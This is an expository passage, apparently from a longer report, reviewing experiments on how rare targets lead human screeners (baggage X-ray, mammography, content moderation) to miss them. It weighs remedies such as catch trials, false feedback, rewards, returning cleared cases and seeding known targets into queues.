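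Fakes can also have visible flaws. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports them in about one in six images from a European airport. The flaws affected 7% of fakes projected into bags but 45% of those projected onto loose items in a tray. When 83 screeners judged 600 of the airport's images, they more easily found threats that lay at an odd angle to the objects around them. The effect was small overall. Without such flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%.

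Adding clear cases to a content moderation queue has another drawback, because the clearest targets may be the most disturbing posts. A moderator who sees 25 disturbing posts a day among 1,000 would see about 35 if the platform added ten more, an increase of 40%.

### Replacing the second reader with catch trials

Chen and Howe tested a more radical plan for breast screening. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The plan would use one initial reader instead, which would free enough time to show that reader many *catch trials*, extra images that always contain a target.

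They simulated both systems, mostly with students. Targets appeared in 4% of images without catch trials and 44% with them. Readers got feedback only on the catch trials. They knew about the added images, since a hospital couldn't hide such a scheme from its radiologists.

In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and there was weak evidence that they also raised sensitivity (d′). The second experiment used blurred discs that resembled tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. The hit rate probably rose again, but the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

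The catch trials raised the share of trials with a target from 4% to 44%, which multiplies the odds of a target by about 19, so a large rise in false alarms isn't surprising. The feedback also encouraged people to say "present", because that was the right answer on every catch trial. Adding known harmless images, with feedback on those too, would at least have shown people their false alarms.

The experiments had only 14 initial readers each, and they compared using catch trials to adding a second reader, not to a single reader working without catch trials. They are good evidence against replacing double reading with catch trials, but weaker evidence about adding a few known cases to an existing system.

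### False feedback and rewards

Without adding cases, an organisation could change what reviewers believe about their performance. In a 2012 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, volunteers searching for rare letters were sometimes told they had missed a target when there was none. They missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They were also earning and losing points, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

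*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested false feedback without points. Untrained volunteers looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which had one. After each block, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. Compared with people who got no feedback, this group missed fewer cancers, raised more false alarms and had a similar d′. They also took longer to decide that an image was normal.

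In a second experiment, people read false feedback that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average. They again raised more false alarms than the control group, but this time they did not miss significantly fewer cancers. Lying to employees is also hard to justify, and a reviewer who discovers the lie may stop believing accurate feedback.

Honest encouragement did better in one of the experiments. People who read an emotive text about the medical importance of the search missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral one, with no measurable rise in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people. Signing a pledge to do their best also didn't help people searching mammograms. Professionals already know their work is important, so they may have less to gain from encouragement.

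Rewards can also direct attention to rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three possible targets, the rarest of which appeared in 5% of all displays. One group could earn seven points for finding the rarest target and one for the most common, while another earned two points for any target. Larger rewards for rare targets reduced the effect of rarity on misses and speed but didn't eliminate it.

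Half of the displays contained some target, so this experiment is more relevant to a rare type of violation in a queue with many violations than to a queue with few violations of any kind. Extra points for one type also give people a reason to report it when they are unsure. An organisation that pays such bonuses should check the false-alarm rate for that type, and might have to penalise false alarms too.

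### Returning a random share of the cleared cases

Another option is to leave some automatically settled cases in the human queue. Suppose software clears 80,000 of 100,000 cases and leaves 20,000 for people. Sending reviewers a random 5% of the cleared cases adds 4,000 reviews, which is 20% more cases but can take much less than 20% more time. If cleared cases take 10 seconds each and the others take 60, the added reviews take about 11 hours and the rest of the queue takes 333.

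Reviewers would then see a plainly harmless case about once in every six. In the earlier example of a filter that clears obvious negatives, prevalence in the queue would fall from 4.7% to 3.9%, which hardly changes the best criterion. Reviewing the retained cases would also catch only one or two of the 30 targets the software had wrongly cleared. The retained cases are more useful for checking the software, and perhaps for reminding reviewers what ordinary cases look like.

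Range-frequency theory suggests that this reminder could change how severely reviewers judge borderline posts. In the earlier queue of seven posts, none of them harmless, a borderline post had a judged severity of 0.17, compared with 0.50 in the full mix. Adding one completely harmless post raises it to 0.39. For this to work, the operator would need to hide which cases the software had cleared, or reviewers may dismiss them without looking.

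None of the experiments on practice blocks, catch trials, false feedback and rewards returned cleared cases to a filtered queue. The closest evidence comes from a training study, *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of safe item and could then search simulated bags effectively for threats. Familiarity with harmless items can therefore help people find targets, but adding a few harmless cases to the queue may not help an experienced reviewer much if they already know what those cases look like.

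Returning a random 5% of the removed cases helps even less when the filter removes obvious positives. In the example, that filter removes only 700 cases, so reviewers would get back 35, scattered among 99,300 others. To see clear targets regularly, they would need a much larger share of the removed cases, or known targets from an archive.

### Grouping cases and stating the mix

Reordering cases may improve performance without adding any reviews. In a 2024 experiment, Gommers and colleagues had 13 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, in different orders. Reading them in order of increasing breast density, rather than in random order, raised the area under the ROC curve slightly, from 0.92 to 0.93, and cut the average time per examination from about 28 seconds to 24. Looking at similar images in a row may help the eye adapt to their background. But grouping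 examinations by a software measure of similarity brought no such benefit.

A moderation platform could group posts by language or by the rule they might break, which would spare reviewers switching between standards. Sorting by the software's score is riskier, because reviewers would see most of the violating posts at one end of the queue, and their threshold for flagging would lag behind as the mix changed. Grouping also means waiting until enough similar posts arrive, which may be unacceptable for urgent ones.

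Telling reviewers how common targets are is just as easy, but it may solve only part of the problem. In *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) distinguish how often people expect a target from how recently they have seen one. Telling reviewers how common targets are can correct their expectations, but it can't replace practice at recognising targets. If the operator also adds easy or known cases to the queue, reviewers should know the share of targets in live cases as well as the share in everything they see.

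### Choosing what to add

Adding known targets to the queue is the natural remedy when a filter has made targets rare and reviewers have become too reluctant to flag them. The number to add depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the added targets multiply the odds that a case is a target by 20, a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will use the threshold that would be best for the live cases if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The table applies this to the filter that acts on obvious positives, which leaves 400 targets among 99,300 cases.

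| Known targets added | Share of targets in the queue | Extra reviews | Weight on a miss, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | – | 1 |
| 600 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| 7,600 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 20 |
| 77,300 | 44% | 78% | 194 |

Real reviewers usually adjust less than this, so the last column is a rough guide, but it suggests that the 44% in the catch-trial experiment would be far too high for most queues.

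The extra false alarms can also be a much greater burden than the added reviews. Suppose seeding lowers the criterion of a reviewer with a d′ of 2 from 1 to 0.5. On this queue, they would find about 77 more live targets and raise about 4,360 more false alarms, or 57 for each extra target. Behind the filter that clears obvious negatives, the same shift would add fewer than five false alarms per extra target. Making reviewers more liberal therefore produces the most false alarms per extra target where targets are rarest, which is also where reviewers are most likely to need the shift.

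After a filter has cleared the obvious negatives, reviewers may report too much because they expect targets to be common. Adding clear negatives can correct that expectation, especially if reviewers get feedback or know the new mix. Without either, reviewers could report even more, because a borderline post looks worse next to harmless ones. Adding clear targets can also backfire if nobody tells reviewers that these cases are known targets. Borderline posts may then look mild by comparison, and reviewers may report fewer of them.

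Before choosing which cases to add, an operator should therefore find out whether reviewers are missing too many targets or raising too many false alarms. If a two-sided filter has made them both miss faint targets and flag harmless oddities, they are probably having trouble telling the two apart. Moving their decision threshold would then only trade one kind of error for the other, so practice with feedback on both faint targets and harmless lookalikes would be better.
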